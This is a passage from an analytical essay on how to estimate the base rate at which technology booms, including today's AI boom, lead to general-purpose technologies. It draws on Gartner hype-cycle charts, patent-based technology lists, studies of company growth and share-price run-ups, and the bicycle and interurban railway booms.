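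A score of 8 is a rating of risk, meaning that AI has the features that made share-price bubbles more likely in the past. Goldfarb told Federal News Network in 2019 that one can only know afterwards whether something was a bubble. Television had many of the same warning signs, but Kirsch said in the same interview that the industry "sort of bailed out those early investors".

The score can also rise without any change in the technology. In 2019, the interviewer wondered whether someone investing in AI should buy Google, Amazon or Facebook, all of which had large businesses besides AI. By 2025, Goldfarb counted pure plays, companies focused on AI, among the factors present. As in the contrast between Cleveland and London, a new way to buy shares in a technology makes a bubble more likely, whatever the technology can do.

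In Maryland Today's *Exploring Bubble Trouble*, an interview marking the book's 2019 release, Goldfarb said that a bubble was forming in machine learning and gave self-driving cars as an example. AI companies' sales have grown rapidly since then. This doesn't prove him wrong, because investors can overpay for a growing industry, but anyone who took his warning to mean that AI would achieve little would have been badly misled.

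A crash would not show whether a technology has lasting importance either. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2006), by the economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, gives one reason, using a mathematical model in which prices can rise and fall even though investors are rational. At first, the new technology is a small part of the economy, and investors can offset the risk that it disappoints by holding other shares. If it looks likely to spread throughout the economy, its risks affect the whole economy and investors can no longer diversify them away, so they pay less for the shares. In this model, the technology's own success can help to bring prices down. Investors can see the pattern afterwards but cannot predict it.

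The four factors don't include sales, which are separate evidence. The writer Derek Thompson has become less confident that AI is a bubble, partly because revenue is surging along with spending. In the usual account of bubbles, which he associates with the economist Carlota Perez, companies build a general-purpose technology too fast and revenue comes too slowly. Thompson regards the AI boom of 2026 as a rare exception. His argument is a fair one about whether share prices are too high, since sales can justify them, but it doesn't show how often technologies with booming sales went on to transform other industries.

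Aviation and radio don't show this either. The aeroplane is on the list of 24 general-purpose technologies. Broadcast radio isn't, and by the reasoning applied earlier to television it belongs on the second rung. The two closest parallels to AI therefore had similar bubbles but reached different rungs. Both industries survived the crash and still exist a century later, but this is weak evidence that AI would do the same, because Goldfarb and Kirsch drew their older cases from lists of major innovations. A technology that had all four factors in 1929 and was gone by 1940 would probably not be among the parallels.

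## Thirty years of Gartner hype-cycle charts

To keep such failures in a sample, someone has to record the technologies before their outcomes are known. The research firm Gartner has published a chart of emerging technologies every year since 1995, and it could not have left a technology off a chart because that technology later failed.

Such a list should include successes and failures at about the same rate, so the odds need no correction. The rates would still differ if Gartner's analysts were good at predicting which technologies would succeed. If they charted 60% of the technologies that later succeeded and 30% of those that later failed, the odds of success calculated from the charts would be twice the true odds. That distortion is mild compared with the earlier example of collective memory, where the odds were nine and a half times too high.

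### How Gartner places a technology

Gartner's charts place each technology on the same curve, the "hype cycle". A breakthrough or product launch attracts attention, and enthusiasm climbs to the "peak of inflated expectations". Early products disappoint, and interest falls into the "trough of disillusionment". Technologies that recover climb the "slope of enlightenment" to the "plateau of productivity", where mainstream adoption begins.

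The curve adapts Howard Fosdick's observation, published in a trade magazine in 1992, that publicity for a new technology peaks well before the technology is useful to a company's IT department. According to the cryptocurrency critic David Gerard, Fosdick did not assume that every technology would recover, whereas Gartner presents the curve as if it were a natural law. Gartner's own guide, *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003), however, says that most technologies conform to the curve but some go "extinct" before the plateau.

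Gartner's analysts decide each position on the chart by consensus. Linden and Fenn explain that early positions depend mostly on the level of hype, and later ones more on performance and adoption. In 2005, according to Out-Law News, more than 300 analysts rated over 1,600 technologies and trends, and Gartner released 68 charts for different fields. The chart of emerging technologies shows only a small selection of the technologies Gartner rates, and Gartner (2024) put 25 on it.

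### Two counts

The venture capitalist Michael Mullany couldn't find a study that compared the old charts with what had happened since, so he wrote *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). It covers all 17 charts from 2000 to 2016, which included more than 200 different technologies. More than 50 of them appeared in only one year. Of those that stayed on the charts for several years, Mullany judged that about a fifth had died before reaching the mainstream. He came to believe that the median technology does not follow the curve, and that people think it does because they remember successes better than failures.

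A technology that disappeared from the charts did not necessarily fail, since Gartner may have renamed it or stopped considering it emerging. Mullany therefore had to judge many outcomes himself. In *Technology adoption swerve* (2017), a MetaFilter discussion of his article, one reader disputed his apparent rating of HTML5, a version of the language used to write web pages, as only a minor success.

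The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, published in August 2024, extended Mullany's work with Gartner's data and further calculations. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies complete the cycle, from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten do not rise again.

The one-in-five figure leaves out technologies that succeeded without a slump, so it is not a success rate. Combining it with the four-in-ten figure gives a rough idea of how many it could leave out. If 20 out of 100 technologies completed the cycle, and they were the four in ten that climbed out of the trough, then about 50 fell into it and 30 stayed there. Of the 50 that never fell in, some came into wide use, as The Economist says social media did, while others faded early or were still on their way up. The share that reached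 widespread adoption could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 70%. Mullany's one-year entries make the top of that range unlikely but don't show where in it the true share lies.

The "six in ten" also includes technologies that hadn't recovered yet. In 2003, Linden and Fenn listed video on demand as a "ghost", a technology that works but that too few people want. Anyone counting that year would have scored it as a failure. It is now an ordinary way to watch television, usually called streaming.

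Even the path of a famous success can be hard to classify. The Economist says cloud computing, the renting of computer power over the internet, rose in "a pretty straight line", without euphoria or a bust. But The Register (2014) reported that Gartner had cloud computing in the trough that year. Cloud computing could therefore count among either the 50 that avoided the trough or the 20 that completed the cycle, depending on the account. Entries can also move backwards. In 2024 Gartner moved cloud AI services from the slope back to the trough, according to THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024).

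People often cite the curve, but few outsiders have checked it. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) notes that few studies have systematically validated it with real-time data.

### Booms in attention

Most of the booms on the charts are not revenue booms, which is the main problem with using the charts to estimate the base rate. Linden and Fenn write that hype peaks when almost no one has adopted the technology and any products perform poorly. They put adoption at under 5% of the potential market even when a technology starts to climb out of the trough. So most of the technologies that died in the trough probably never had large sales, and counting them as failed revenue booms would make the base rate too low.

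Counting only technologies that had a revenue boom could change the base rate a lot. Suppose two of 200 charted technologies, or 1%, became general-purpose. If only 40 of the 200 ever had a revenue boom, and both successes were among them, the base rate for revenue booms would be 5%.

The charts also miss some booms and add others late. Linden and Fenn describe instant messaging and text messaging as "fast-track" technologies, which spread without much fanfare and bypassed the peak and the trough. Gerard points out that the smartphone first appeared in 2006, already on the slope of enlightenment. Such late entries reintroduce hindsight, because analysts could already see that people were buying the product. A researcher could avoid this by using only technologies that Gartner first charted before their peak, but that would exclude the smartphone.

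"Widespread adoption" is also a much lower bar than general-purpose use. Gartner's plateau begins when about 30% of a technology's target audience has adopted it, and that audience can be small. Linden and Fenn give the example of mesh networks, in which wireless devices pass signals to one another, and which they expected to matter mainly to wireless network companies. If 30% of those companies adopted mesh networks, the technology would reach the plateau even if no other firms used it. In July 2014, speech recognition was the only technology on the plateau. It had been on the first chart in 1995, when, according to Mullany, people thought it was nearly ready. Millions of people now use it, but it probably belongs on the second rung of the ladder of outcomes, with television.

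### One technology, two names

Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle* (2022) notes that the 1995 chart had an entry near the peak called "Information Superhighway". Hardly anyone uses the phrase now, so a researcher who tracks names would record a technology that attracted great enthusiasm and then disappeared. A researcher who tracks what the name referred to would probably record the internet, which is on the list of 24 general-purpose technologies. The entry could arguably also count as interactive television, another of Linden and Fenn's ghosts, because many people in the early 1990s expected the superhighway to bring it.

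How much this choice matters depends on the definition of success. Suppose a sample contains the superhighway and 200 other technologies, and that 80 of the others reached widespread adoption and two became general-purpose.

| Definition of success | Superhighway counted as a failure | Superhighway counted as the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread adoption | 80 of 201 (39.8%) | 81 of 201 (40.3%) |
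| General-purpose technology | 2 of 201 (1.0%) | 3 of 201 (1.5%) |

The rate of widespread adoption barely changes, but the general-purpose rate rises by half. This choice doesn't arise in Mullany's review, which starts in 2000. That start date also excludes the charts from the years when the internet took off, which is a serious omission when there are so few general-purpose technologies.

Artificial intelligence raises the opposite problem, because one name covers several technologies. Linden and Fenn called it a "phoenix" that keeps cycling between enthusiasm and disillusionment. They also listed expert systems, programs built from rules supplied by human specialists, among the AI technologies of the 1980s that had shrunk to niche uses. The Economist traces the pattern back to the 1960s, when an early chatbot called ELIZA caused excitement, and mentions "AI winters" in the 1970s and 1990s.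 Counting booms instead of names changes AI from one undecided case to at least two disappointments, in the 1960s and 1980s, and one undecided case.

### A list built from patents and earnings calls

In *The diffusion of disruptive technologies*, Bloom, Hassan and colleagues (2021) built their list from texts written at the time rather than from one firm's choice of entries. They started with every two-word phrase in about three million American patents and narrowed these down in steps.

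| Step | Phrases left |
|---|---|
| Collect all two-word phrases in patents awarded from 1976 to 2016 | 17 million |
| Remove phrases found in a sample of general English from before 1970 | 1.5 million |
| Keep phrases whose patents had enough citations in total | 35,063 |
| Keep phrases from more than 100 earnings calls that were at least ten times as frequent in their peak year as in 2002 | 305 |
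| Remove vague phrases, problems and older technologies by hand | 105 |

Bloom and colleagues used 321,373 earnings calls held between 2002 and 2019. In these quarterly calls, managers of listed companies discuss results with investment analysts. Bloom and colleagues then used Wikipedia's definitions to help sort the 105 phrases into 29 technologies. For instance, "smart phones" and "mobile devices" both count as smart devices.

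These steps exclude the most common kind of failure, a technology that few companies ever discussed, because they require more than 100 calls. A technology that companies discussed eagerly and then abandoned could still qualify, because the tenfold rise only has to hold for its peak year. Mentions of touch screens and of RFID, the radio tags used to track goods, did rise and then fall. Bloom and colleagues presume that these had become too commonplace to bring up. That seems right for touch screens, but mentions of a failed technology would follow the same pattern, so earnings calls alone aren't enough to tell the two cases apart.

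The 29 technologies include virtual reality, 3D printing and self-driving cars, all of which had uncertain prospects in 2019. Bloom and colleagues counted 3.7 million job adverts that mentioned cloud computing but only 711 that mentioned fingerprint sensors. The researchers call all 29 "disruptive" and argue that each had significant effects on American businesses and jobs, but that range is too wide for all of them to be general-purpose technologies.

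The sorting by hand also matters. Bloom and colleagues removed "smart grid", the use of digital controls in electricity networks, because the technology dated from the 1980s and interest in it had only revived. This makes sense in a study of how new technologies spread, but a study of booms might well count a revival.

The list grew from 20 technologies in *The Geography of New Technologies* (Bloom, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) to 1,286 in a later version of the research, *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2024). The later paper no longer required a technology to come up in earnings calls. It looked instead for a burst of patenting, defined as at least 10% annual growth for five years in a row, once the technology had reached 100 citation-weighted patents.

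This version is much more useful for a base rate because it can include technologies of little commercial importance. Only 276 of the 1,286, or 21%, came up in more than 100 earnings calls. The rest include suction filtration and the ultrasonic horn, a tool that transmits high-frequency vibrations. Hindsight still has some influence, since a technology needs patents that later inventors cited and a Wikipedia page that describes it, and a forgotten technology may have neither. The 21% is the share of patenting booms that big companies came to talk about, so it is weak evidence about sales and even weaker evidence about general-purpose use.

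### Generative AI in the trough

Generative AI offers a test of how well attention tracks sales. BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024) dates its first appearance on Gartner's chart to 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release. In August 2024 Gartner announced that generative AI was past the peak, and in 2025 Gartner's separate chart for AI placed it in the trough. The Economist's *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment* describes a technology executive whose corporate clients kept saying they were frustrated and disappointed.

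But by You and Bye's figures, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled between the start of 2026 and August. Business use had also been growing while enthusiasm cooled. In the Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose from about 5% in mid-2024 to about 9% a year later, already more than one would expect from Linden and Fenn's guide for a technology in the trough.

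In 2025, anyone who applied The Economist's figures would have given generative AI a 40% chance of recovering, although its sales had not slumped. The chart's trough represents disappointment, and customers were disappointed, so the chart was not exactly wrong. Gartner writes of its latest AI chart that concerns about generative AI have shifted from what the models can do to whether applications are reliable and earn back their cost. A company can have both concerns about a product and still buy more of it every quarter. The charts can therefore supply a list of technologies that includes the failures, but a researcher would have to look up each one's sales separately.

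## Company sales and share prices: cases picked by a fixed rule

Company accounts make sales easy to look up, but someone still has to choose which companies to compare. In spring 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* looked for a company in any industry or era that had grown as fast as Anthropic at a similar size, and found none. It compares Anthropic with Zoom, whose sales roughly quadrupled during the pandemic, and with the data company Snowflake, which took ten years to reach $1 billion a year. It also mentions Google, whose sales grew from about $400 million in 2002 to $6 billion in 2005, and Standard Oil, which took 34 years to come close to a monopoly.

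The article may well be right that Anthropic's growth is unprecedented, but nobody can work out a base rate from these cases. They are companies that came to mind, so another writer would have chosen different ones, and the measure changes from one company to the next.

To avoid hand-picking cases, a researcher can define fast growth in advance, then include every case in the source list that meets the definition, however obscure. Financial researchers have done this with company sales and share prices, and their methods can be adapted to the sales of a technology.

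### How rare fast growth is

In *The Base Rate Book*, Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd (2016) studied the world's 1,000 most valuable listed companies from 1950 to 2015, including companies that no longer exist. They adjusted sales for inflation and calculated each company's growth over every period of one, three, five and ten years. Of the 49,874 five-year observations, 639 (1.3%) had growth above 45% a year, which multiplies sales by at least 6.4 over five years.

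Small companies managed this far more often than large ones. The table gives the share of observations with growth above 45% a year.

| Sales at the start (2015 dollars) | Over 3 years | Over 5 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $325 million | 11.3% | 7.2% | 2.1% |
| $700 million to $1.25 billion | 2.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| $4.5 billion to $7 billion | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Over $25 billion | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
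| All companies | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

Mauboussin and colleagues use Tesla as an example. In February 2015, Elon Musk hoped that its sales would grow by 50% a year for a decade, which would take them from about $6 billion to almost $350 billion. No company that started at Tesla's size had managed even 45% a year, and only about one in 500 had managed 30% to 35%. Tesla's sales in 2025 were under $100 billion, although even that was among the fastest growth for companies of that starting size.

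Going from $10 billion to $100 billion in a decade takes growth of 26% a year. In the same data, among companies that started with $7 billion to $12 billion, only about 0.4% of ten-year observations show growth of 25% or more a year.

Some survivorship bias remains, because the ten-year figures include only companies that lasted ten years. About half of all listed companies disappear within ten years of listing, mostly through mergers and takeovers. But even if half of the ten-year observations were missing, and none of the missing companies had grown fast, the 0.4% would fall only to 0.2%, a small correction compared with the one for forgotten technologies.

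Choosing the 1,000 most valuable companies is probably a bigger problem. A company with small sales often gets onto such a list because investors already expect it to grow, so the figures in the top row are likely too high for small companies in general.

Fast growth in the past is also a poor guide to which companies will keep growing. *Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, by Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, found that long-term earnings growth persisted no more than expected by chance.

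### OpenAI's forecast

*Bayes and Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) applied the method to AI. In autumn 2025, OpenAI projected that its revenue would grow from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, or 108% a year. The paper compared this with the growth of American listed companies that started with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion in 2024 dollars. In 18,897 five-year observations between 1950 and 2024, no company grew that fast, and average growth was 7% a year.

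An event that has never happened can still have a probability above zero. One rule of thumb divides three by the number of observations, which gives 0.016%. But the observations come from only 2,229 companies, and they overlap. For example, a company's growth from 2001 to 2006 is mostly the same as its growth from 2002 to 2007. Dividing three by the number of companies instead gives 0.13%, about eight times as much.

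They also calculate that OpenAI's target is about 9.5 standard deviations above the average. This figure is less informative than it looks because it is based on a normal distribution of growth rates. They explain in a note that about 0.1% of companies grew by 55% to 60% a year, which would be practically impossible under a normal distribution.

Mauboussin and Callahan treat the base rate as a starting point and give two reasons to raise the estimate: ChatGPT's rapid adoption and OpenAI's revenue growth of about 250% in 2025. OpenAI has so far exceeded its forecast. Steady growth towards $145 billion would have meant revenue of about $16 billion in 2026, but annualised revenue had passed $40 billion by August, according to You and Bye.

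Oracle, the other example, shows why companies are an awkward unit for studying technologies. Oracle forecast that its cloud infrastructure sales would grow from $10 billion to $166 billion in five years, or 75% a year. But that business made up only 17% of Oracle's sales at the start. If the rest of the company stayed the same size, Oracle's total sales would grow by 30% a year, and a search for companies growing by 45% a year would miss the boom.

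### Four companies on the ladder

A company can also grow very fast without a new technology. Moderna, Cheniere Energy, Uber and Google each grew from less than $1 billion in yearly sales to roughly $10 billion or more within four years. The table places the product each was selling on the ladder of outcomes and lists any larger technology separately.

| Company | What customers bought | Rung | Larger technology |
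|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna | Covid-19 vaccine | 1, so far | Messenger-RNA medicines (undecided) |
| Cheniere Energy | Liquefied natural gas | Not a new technology | None |
| Uber | Rides ordered through an app | 2 | The internet (rung 3) |
| Google | Search advertising | 2 | The internet (rung 3) |

Moderna's sales rose from under $1 billion in 2020 to more than $18 billion in 2021, then fell by over 80% by 2024. Moderna is on the first rung, even though its vaccine worked, because the ladder measures lasting economic reach rather than usefulness. The spike came from a pandemic and large government orders, so it is very weak evidence of how widely medicine will eventually use messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making proteins into the body's cells.

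Cheniere exports liquefied natural gas, which tankers had carried for about half a century before the company's sales surged. Sales surged because cheap shale gas had made American exports attractive and Cheniere had built a terminal to ship the gas. Cheniere therefore doesn't belong in the count, even as a failed technology boom.

None of the three remaining cases reached the third rung. Crediting Uber and Google with the success of the internet would change the result to two out of three, just as crediting the light bulb with the success of electric power would change the result for that case.

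Adding up the sales of every company that sells a given technology is better than tracking single companies. The total includes booms inside large companies like Oracle, and unlike a single company's sales, it doesn't jump when one seller buys another.

### Industries whose shares doubled

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, grouped companies in this way, although they studied share prices. They sorted American listed companies into 48 industries and recorded a "run-up" whenever an industry met four conditions:

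- Its shares had returned at least 100% over the past two years.
- That return was at least 100 percentage points higher than the return on the whole market.
- The shares had returned at least 50% over five years, which rules out most recoveries from a slump.
- The industry included at least ten listed companies.

They dated each run-up to the first month in which the industry qualified, then ignored that industry for two years to avoid counting the same run-up twice. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% from any point in the following two years.

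Greenwood, Shleifer and You found 40 run-ups between 1928 and 2012, of which 21 crashed. Their 2016 working paper reported 41 run-ups and 22 crashes under the same conditions, so the count can vary slightly even under a fixed rule. In other countries, the same method identified 107 run-ups, of which 53 crashed.

The list includes famous episodes, such as utilities in 1929 and computer software in 1999, and obscure ones. Healthcare shares, for example, more than doubled in the two years to April 1978, then rose by over 65% a year for the next three years. Software appears three times, in 1978, 1992 and 1999, but someone working from memory would probably think only of 1999, the only one of the three run-ups that ended in a crash.

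How the data treat failed companies matters here, as it did for mutual funds. The share prices come from the Center for Research in Security Prices (CRSP), which describes its records as free of survivor bias because they include inactive securities as well as active ones. But the records can include a failed company and still omit its final loss. Shumway (1997), in *The Delisting Bias in CRSP Data*, found that the correct final return was missing for most stocks that had left an exchange since 1962 for bankruptcy or other negative reasons, and that the missing returns were large.

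Gaps of this kind make a failing industry look healthier than it was. They probably have little effect on the count of crashes, because Greenwood and colleagues weight companies by market value and a company close to bankruptcy has little. The ten-company minimum is a more serious limitation for studying new technologies, because a technology with only three or four listed producers could boom and collapse without entering the sample.

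### What the threshold does

Greenwood and colleagues repeated the search with lower and higher thresholds for the two-year rise.

| Minimum rise over two years | Run-ups | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 150% removes more than nine-tenths of the cases and quadruples the crash rate, so "half of all booms crash" is true only of booms of a certain size. For comparison, the chance of a crash in any two-year period was 14%. The highest threshold leaves so few cases that one more or one fewer crash would change the rate by almost seven percentage points.

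The number of cases also depends on how finely the researcher divides industries. Four of the run-ups around 1999 belonged to the dot-com boom: software, hardware, electronic equipment, and measuring and control equipment. Another four, including cars and utilities, belonged to the boom of the late 1920s. All eight crashed. Counting each boom as one case leaves 34 run-ups and 15 crashes, which lowers the crash rate from 53% to 44%.

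Greenwood and colleagues chose not to merge them, because an investor at the time could not have known which industries would later seem part of the same episode. Instead, they adjusted their statistical tests to allow for run-ups in the same year to be related.

In run-ups that ended in a crash, share prices had become more volatile than in the others, more of the gain had come in the second year, and younger companies' shares had risen disproportionately. More companies had issued new shares (34% on average, against 22%), and the stock market as a whole was more expensive relative to earnings. With 11 characteristics and only 40 cases, some differences would appear by chance, but six of the 11 passed a test designed to limit false findings to about 10% of the differences accepted.

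Sales growth was not one of the six. Sales had grown quickly both in the run-ups that crashed and in those that didn't, so strong sales did not show that share prices were safe. This evidence is weakest for the companies most relevant to technology booms, because the measure leaves out newly listed firms without two years of accounts.

### Most booms did not crash

In *Bubble Investing*, Goetzmann (2015) applied a different rule to about 40 national stock markets between 1900 and 2014 and found far fewer crashes. There were 72 cases in which a market at least doubled within a calendar year. In the following year, the market lost at least half its value in three cases and doubled again in six. Five years after the boom, it stood at less than half its level at the end of the boom year in 11 cases (15%) and had at least doubled from that level in 19 (26%).

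Allowing three years for the market to double gives 460 booms. Five years later, 10% of the markets with data had halved and 22% had doubled again. The chance of halving over any five-year period was about 6%, so a crash was more likely after a boom, but the great majority of booms did not end in one.

The gap between these results and a 53% crash rate has at least two causes. A single industry is usually more volatile than a whole national market, and the two studies define a crash differently. Greenwood and colleagues count any fall of 40% or more within two years, even if prices had first risen much further, whereas Goetzmann compares the market's later level with its level at the end of the boom. Precious-metal shares, for example, qualified as a run-up in December 1979, roughly doubled again and then fell by 48% from their peak. Greenwood and colleagues count this as a crash, although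 the shares were still 9% above their December 1979 level two years later.

Some of Goetzmann's data came from indexes that the League of Nations and then the United Nations published at the time. These indexes included markets that later closed because of war or revolution. Goetzmann recorded a loss of 99% or 100% for markets known to have closed this way, and did not add others by tracing today's markets backwards, because that would have selected for survival.

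As a further check, Goetzmann treated every missing observation as a total loss. Crashes became more frequent, but a boom still raised the risk of a crash only slightly. Someone counting technologies could run the same test by scoring every technology that vanishes from the records as a failure. The resulting base rate would be too low if some had only changed their names, but it would show how much the missing outcomes could matter.

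An older example from Goetzmann's paper shows how much the time window matters. Shares in the Casa di San Giorgio, a financial institution in Genoa, doubled in 1602 and did not return to their earlier level until 1683, so over five or even fifty years this counts as a boom without a crash.

### A rule for revenue booms

The same approach can define a revenue boom. A technology had one if, within five years, its yearly sales in a country rose from at most 0.01% to at least 0.05% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the country produces in a year). In the United States today, this means growing from about $3 billion to about $16 billion.

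The unit is a product or service as buyers knew it at the time, with the sales of all its sellers combined. Each purchase should count once, which is difficult when sellers record revenue differently. According to You and Bye, when customers buy AI through a cloud platform, OpenAI records only its own share of the payment, while Anthropic records the full amount. Adding the platform's revenue to Anthropic's would count the same purchase twice.

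The minimum size is a share of GDP because a fixed sum of money is a larger part of the economy in some periods than in others. One billion dollars was almost 1% of American GDP in 1929 but is about 0.003% today. Adjusting for inflation removes only part of the difference, because the economy is also about 20 times larger in real terms.

The growth condition sets a starting level and a finishing level, not just a fivefold or tenfold increase. Every new product's sales start from zero, so they can grow a thousandfold, from $1,000 to $1 million, without the product becoming important. To go from 0.01% to 0.05% in five years, sales must grow about 38% a year faster than the economy.

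For the time window, a boom begins in the first year that sales reach 0.05% of GDP after rising fast enough. An observer could have identified the boom that year, without knowing when sales would peak. A technology can have another boom only after its sales fall back below 0.01% of GDP. The sample should start when suitable records start, regardless of which famous booms that includes or leaves out. Starting in 1900 instead of 1890, for instance, would leave out the bicycle boom.

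Google's early sales show how easily a case can move in or out of the sample, because the apparent speed of growth depends heavily on the starting year. The Axios figures for 2002 to 2005 imply growth of almost 150% a year, while Battelle Media's *How on Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years* (2025) starts from nearly $1.5 billion in 2003 and finds growth of just over 70% a year for five years. The table applies four rules to Google, but it is only an illustration because it compares worldwide sales with American GDP and leaves out other search companies.

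| Rule | Google's sales | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.01% of GDP or less to 0.05% or more in five years | 0.004% in 2002, 0.08% in 2006 | Included |
| The same rise in three years | 0.004% in 2002, 0.046% in 2005 | Excluded |
| Tenfold growth in three years | $400 million in 2002, $6 billion in 2005 | Included |
| Tenfold growth in three years, starting from at least $1 billion | $1.5 billion in 2003, $10.6 billion in 2006 | Excluded |

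None of these rules is the correct one. Greenwood and colleagues call their own cutoffs "somewhat arbitrary", and so are 0.01%, 0.05% and five years. Researchers should therefore choose the main rule before looking at the outcomes and also report results for other thresholds. Otherwise they may be tempted to adjust the thresholds until a favourite example qualifies.

The choice will probably affect the base rate as well as the number of cases. General-purpose technologies tend to become large industries, so lowering the minimum size should mostly add failures. Suppose the main rule yields 40 booms, two of which led to general-purpose technologies, and a lower minimum adds 60 booms and no successes. The base rate would fall from 5% to 2%. Shortening the time allowed for growth could raise or lower the base rate, because it would remove slower successes as well as slower failures. A technology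 that spread as gradually as the steam engine might not qualify under any of these rules, and the count would then leave it out.

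## Finding forgotten booms: bicycles, interurban railways and CB radio

Choosing booms by a rule requires sales figures, and company databases are little help with products that came and went before 1950. But governments and trade publishers counted many of these products while people were still buying them. The compilers could not know which products would last, so their records include failures that later histories leave out.

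Manufacturing censuses are a good place to start. The Census Bureau's *1900 Census* has special reports on locomotives, typewriters, pens and pencils, bicycles and tricycles, and many other products. *1905 Manufactures*, from the next census, covers bicycles again. A researcher can go through successive censuses, note every product whose sales jumped, and find out what became of it. Trade directories help count the firms that made or sold a product, and licence records help count its users. The business press covers the years between censuses and is often the only evidence of what people expected at the time.

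### Bicycles in the 1890s

Americans bought about 10,300 bicycles in 1885 and almost 30,000 in 1890, according to estimates in the work of the cycling historian Thomas Burr. Burr writes in *French Expansion, American Collapse 1890–1910* that cycling became fashionable among French aristocrats in 1893 and that wealthy Americans brought the fashion home from Paris the next year. The American market doubled in 1895 and almost doubled again in 1896. The two censuses, of production in 1899 and 1904, show how quickly the industry then shrank.

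| American bicycle industry | 1900 census | 1905 census | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | 312 | 101 | 68% |
| Capital | $29.8 million | $5.9 million | 80% |
| Value of products | $31.9 million | $5.2 million | 84% |
| Bicycles made | 1,182,691 | 250,487 | 79% |

The last row comes from Bikecult's *Bicycles and Automobiles in Selected Countries in Millions, 1985-88*, which is less reliable for other years. It gives the same figure, 1,182,850, for every year from 1900 to 1903, which looks like a placeholder. Taken literally, it would mean that the industry held steady for four years and then collapsed in one. Its figure for 1890 is 340,000 bicycles, more than ten times Burr's, while *Motorcycles and Bicycles* gives 40,000.

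The rule proposed earlier requires sales to grow from at most 0.01% of GDP to at least 0.05% within five years. At roughly $100 each, the 1890 figure of 30,000 bicycles would already have been about 0.02% of GDP. Sales were close to 0.01% in 1885 and took about eight years to reach 0.05%, so bicycles, one of the best-known crazes of the nineteenth century, may narrowly fail the test.

Manufacturers behaved as if demand would keep growing. Burr quotes an 1896 trade paper on newcomers "equipped only with hope and nerve". By mid-1897 the same paper was warning of overproduction, and in 1898 more than 300 firms entered the industry while more than 500 left. Pope, the leading maker, charged at least $125 for its Columbia bicycles in 1894. By late 1899 most models cost $50, and the retailer Sears was selling a basic bicycle for $13.95.

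Burr shows that the collapse came too early for cars to explain it, although they are the usual explanation and *Motorcycles and Bicycles* repeats it. At least a million Americans had given up cycling by 1903, but American factories made only 11,000 cars that year. Burr argues instead that the rich switched to cars as a fashion, and that the middle classes, who mostly couldn't afford cars, stopped cycling because workers had started to ride cheap bicycles. At least one former rider admitted to stopping because bicycles had become so "common", but most of the evidence about motives is remarks in the trade press, so it is weaker than the evidence about dates.

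In France, the number of registered bicycles rose every year from 1893 to 1914, so the bicycle belongs on the second rung of the ladder of outcomes there, as a lasting but bounded industry. It belongs on the first rung in the United States, where the industry collapsed. Even the American classification depends on the period examined. According to Berto's *The Great American Bicycle Boom*, Americans were buying seven million bicycles a year by the early 1970s. Sales then jumped to 14 million a year for three years and fell back to seven million. Few people outside the trade remember this second boom.

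### Interurban railways, about 1900 to 1930

Interurbans were electric trains, usually a single car, that ran between medium-sized towns. They often ran every hour and would stop at a crossroads or even a farm, while a steam train might stop at the nearest town only once or twice a day.

Burns's *Railroads In The 1900s (1900–1910)* gives figures from the standard history of the interurbans, by George Hilton and John Due. The United States had 7 miles of interurban line in 1889, 2,107 in 1900 and 15,580 at the peak in 1916. From 1917, companies closed more miles than they opened. They abandoned over 1,000 miles a year in the early 1930s, and only a handful of lines were left when the country entered the Second World War.

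Expectations for interurbans had been unrealistically high. According to Invention & Technology's *The Wrong Track*, promoters planned more than 300 lines in Indiana alone. They proposed 29 in one Ohio valley and completed none. In 1916, Charles Henry, a railway president who had popularised the word "interurban", predicted that "the fad feature of automobile riding will gradually wear off".

Cars and paved roads took most of the interurbans' passengers in the 1920s, and most of the surviving companies failed in the Depression. But the business had been weak from the start, with returns on investment usually below 3%. In 1906 and 1907, several Midwestern states limited steam railway fares to two cents a mile, which removed the interurbans' price advantage on longer journeys. A financial panic in 1907 then cut off most new investment. The network kept growing for nine more years, so its growth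 was a poor guide to whether the companies could survive.

A proper count would use the fares passengers paid, because mileage measures only what companies built. The Census Bureau's *Street and Electric Railways*, for 1902, covers the traffic and earnings of interurbans, but later series often merge them with city streetcars. *The Transportation Industries, 1889-1946* (Barger, 1951) gives passenger numbers for the two together. *Streetcar And Interurban Deployment In The United States* (Li, Lahoorpoor and Levinson, 2026) also combines their track lengths, which peaked at 50,120 miles in 1918. Interurbans made up roughly three-tenths of that, so a researcher with only the combined series could easily miss their boom.

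Li and colleagues took their data from investment directories published at the time. They fitted a logistic curve, the S-shape that often describes how a technology spreads. It accounts for 89% of the variation between 1894 and 1926 and levels off at about 52,300 miles. A logistic curve can only rise and flatten, so even one that fits the boom well cannot predict a collapse.

Even the date and size of the peak depend on the source. The magazine Trains gives a peak of 18,100 miles in 1917, 16% more than Hilton and Due's figure, presumably because Trains counts some long suburban lines as interurbans.

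The interurbans left little technology to other industries, but they shaped some cities. The builder of the Pacific Electric system in Los Angeles made as much from selling land as from carrying passengers, and *Railways, Interurban* credits interurbans with a crucial role in the city's layout. In Milwaukee, the main interstate highway follows an old interurban route.

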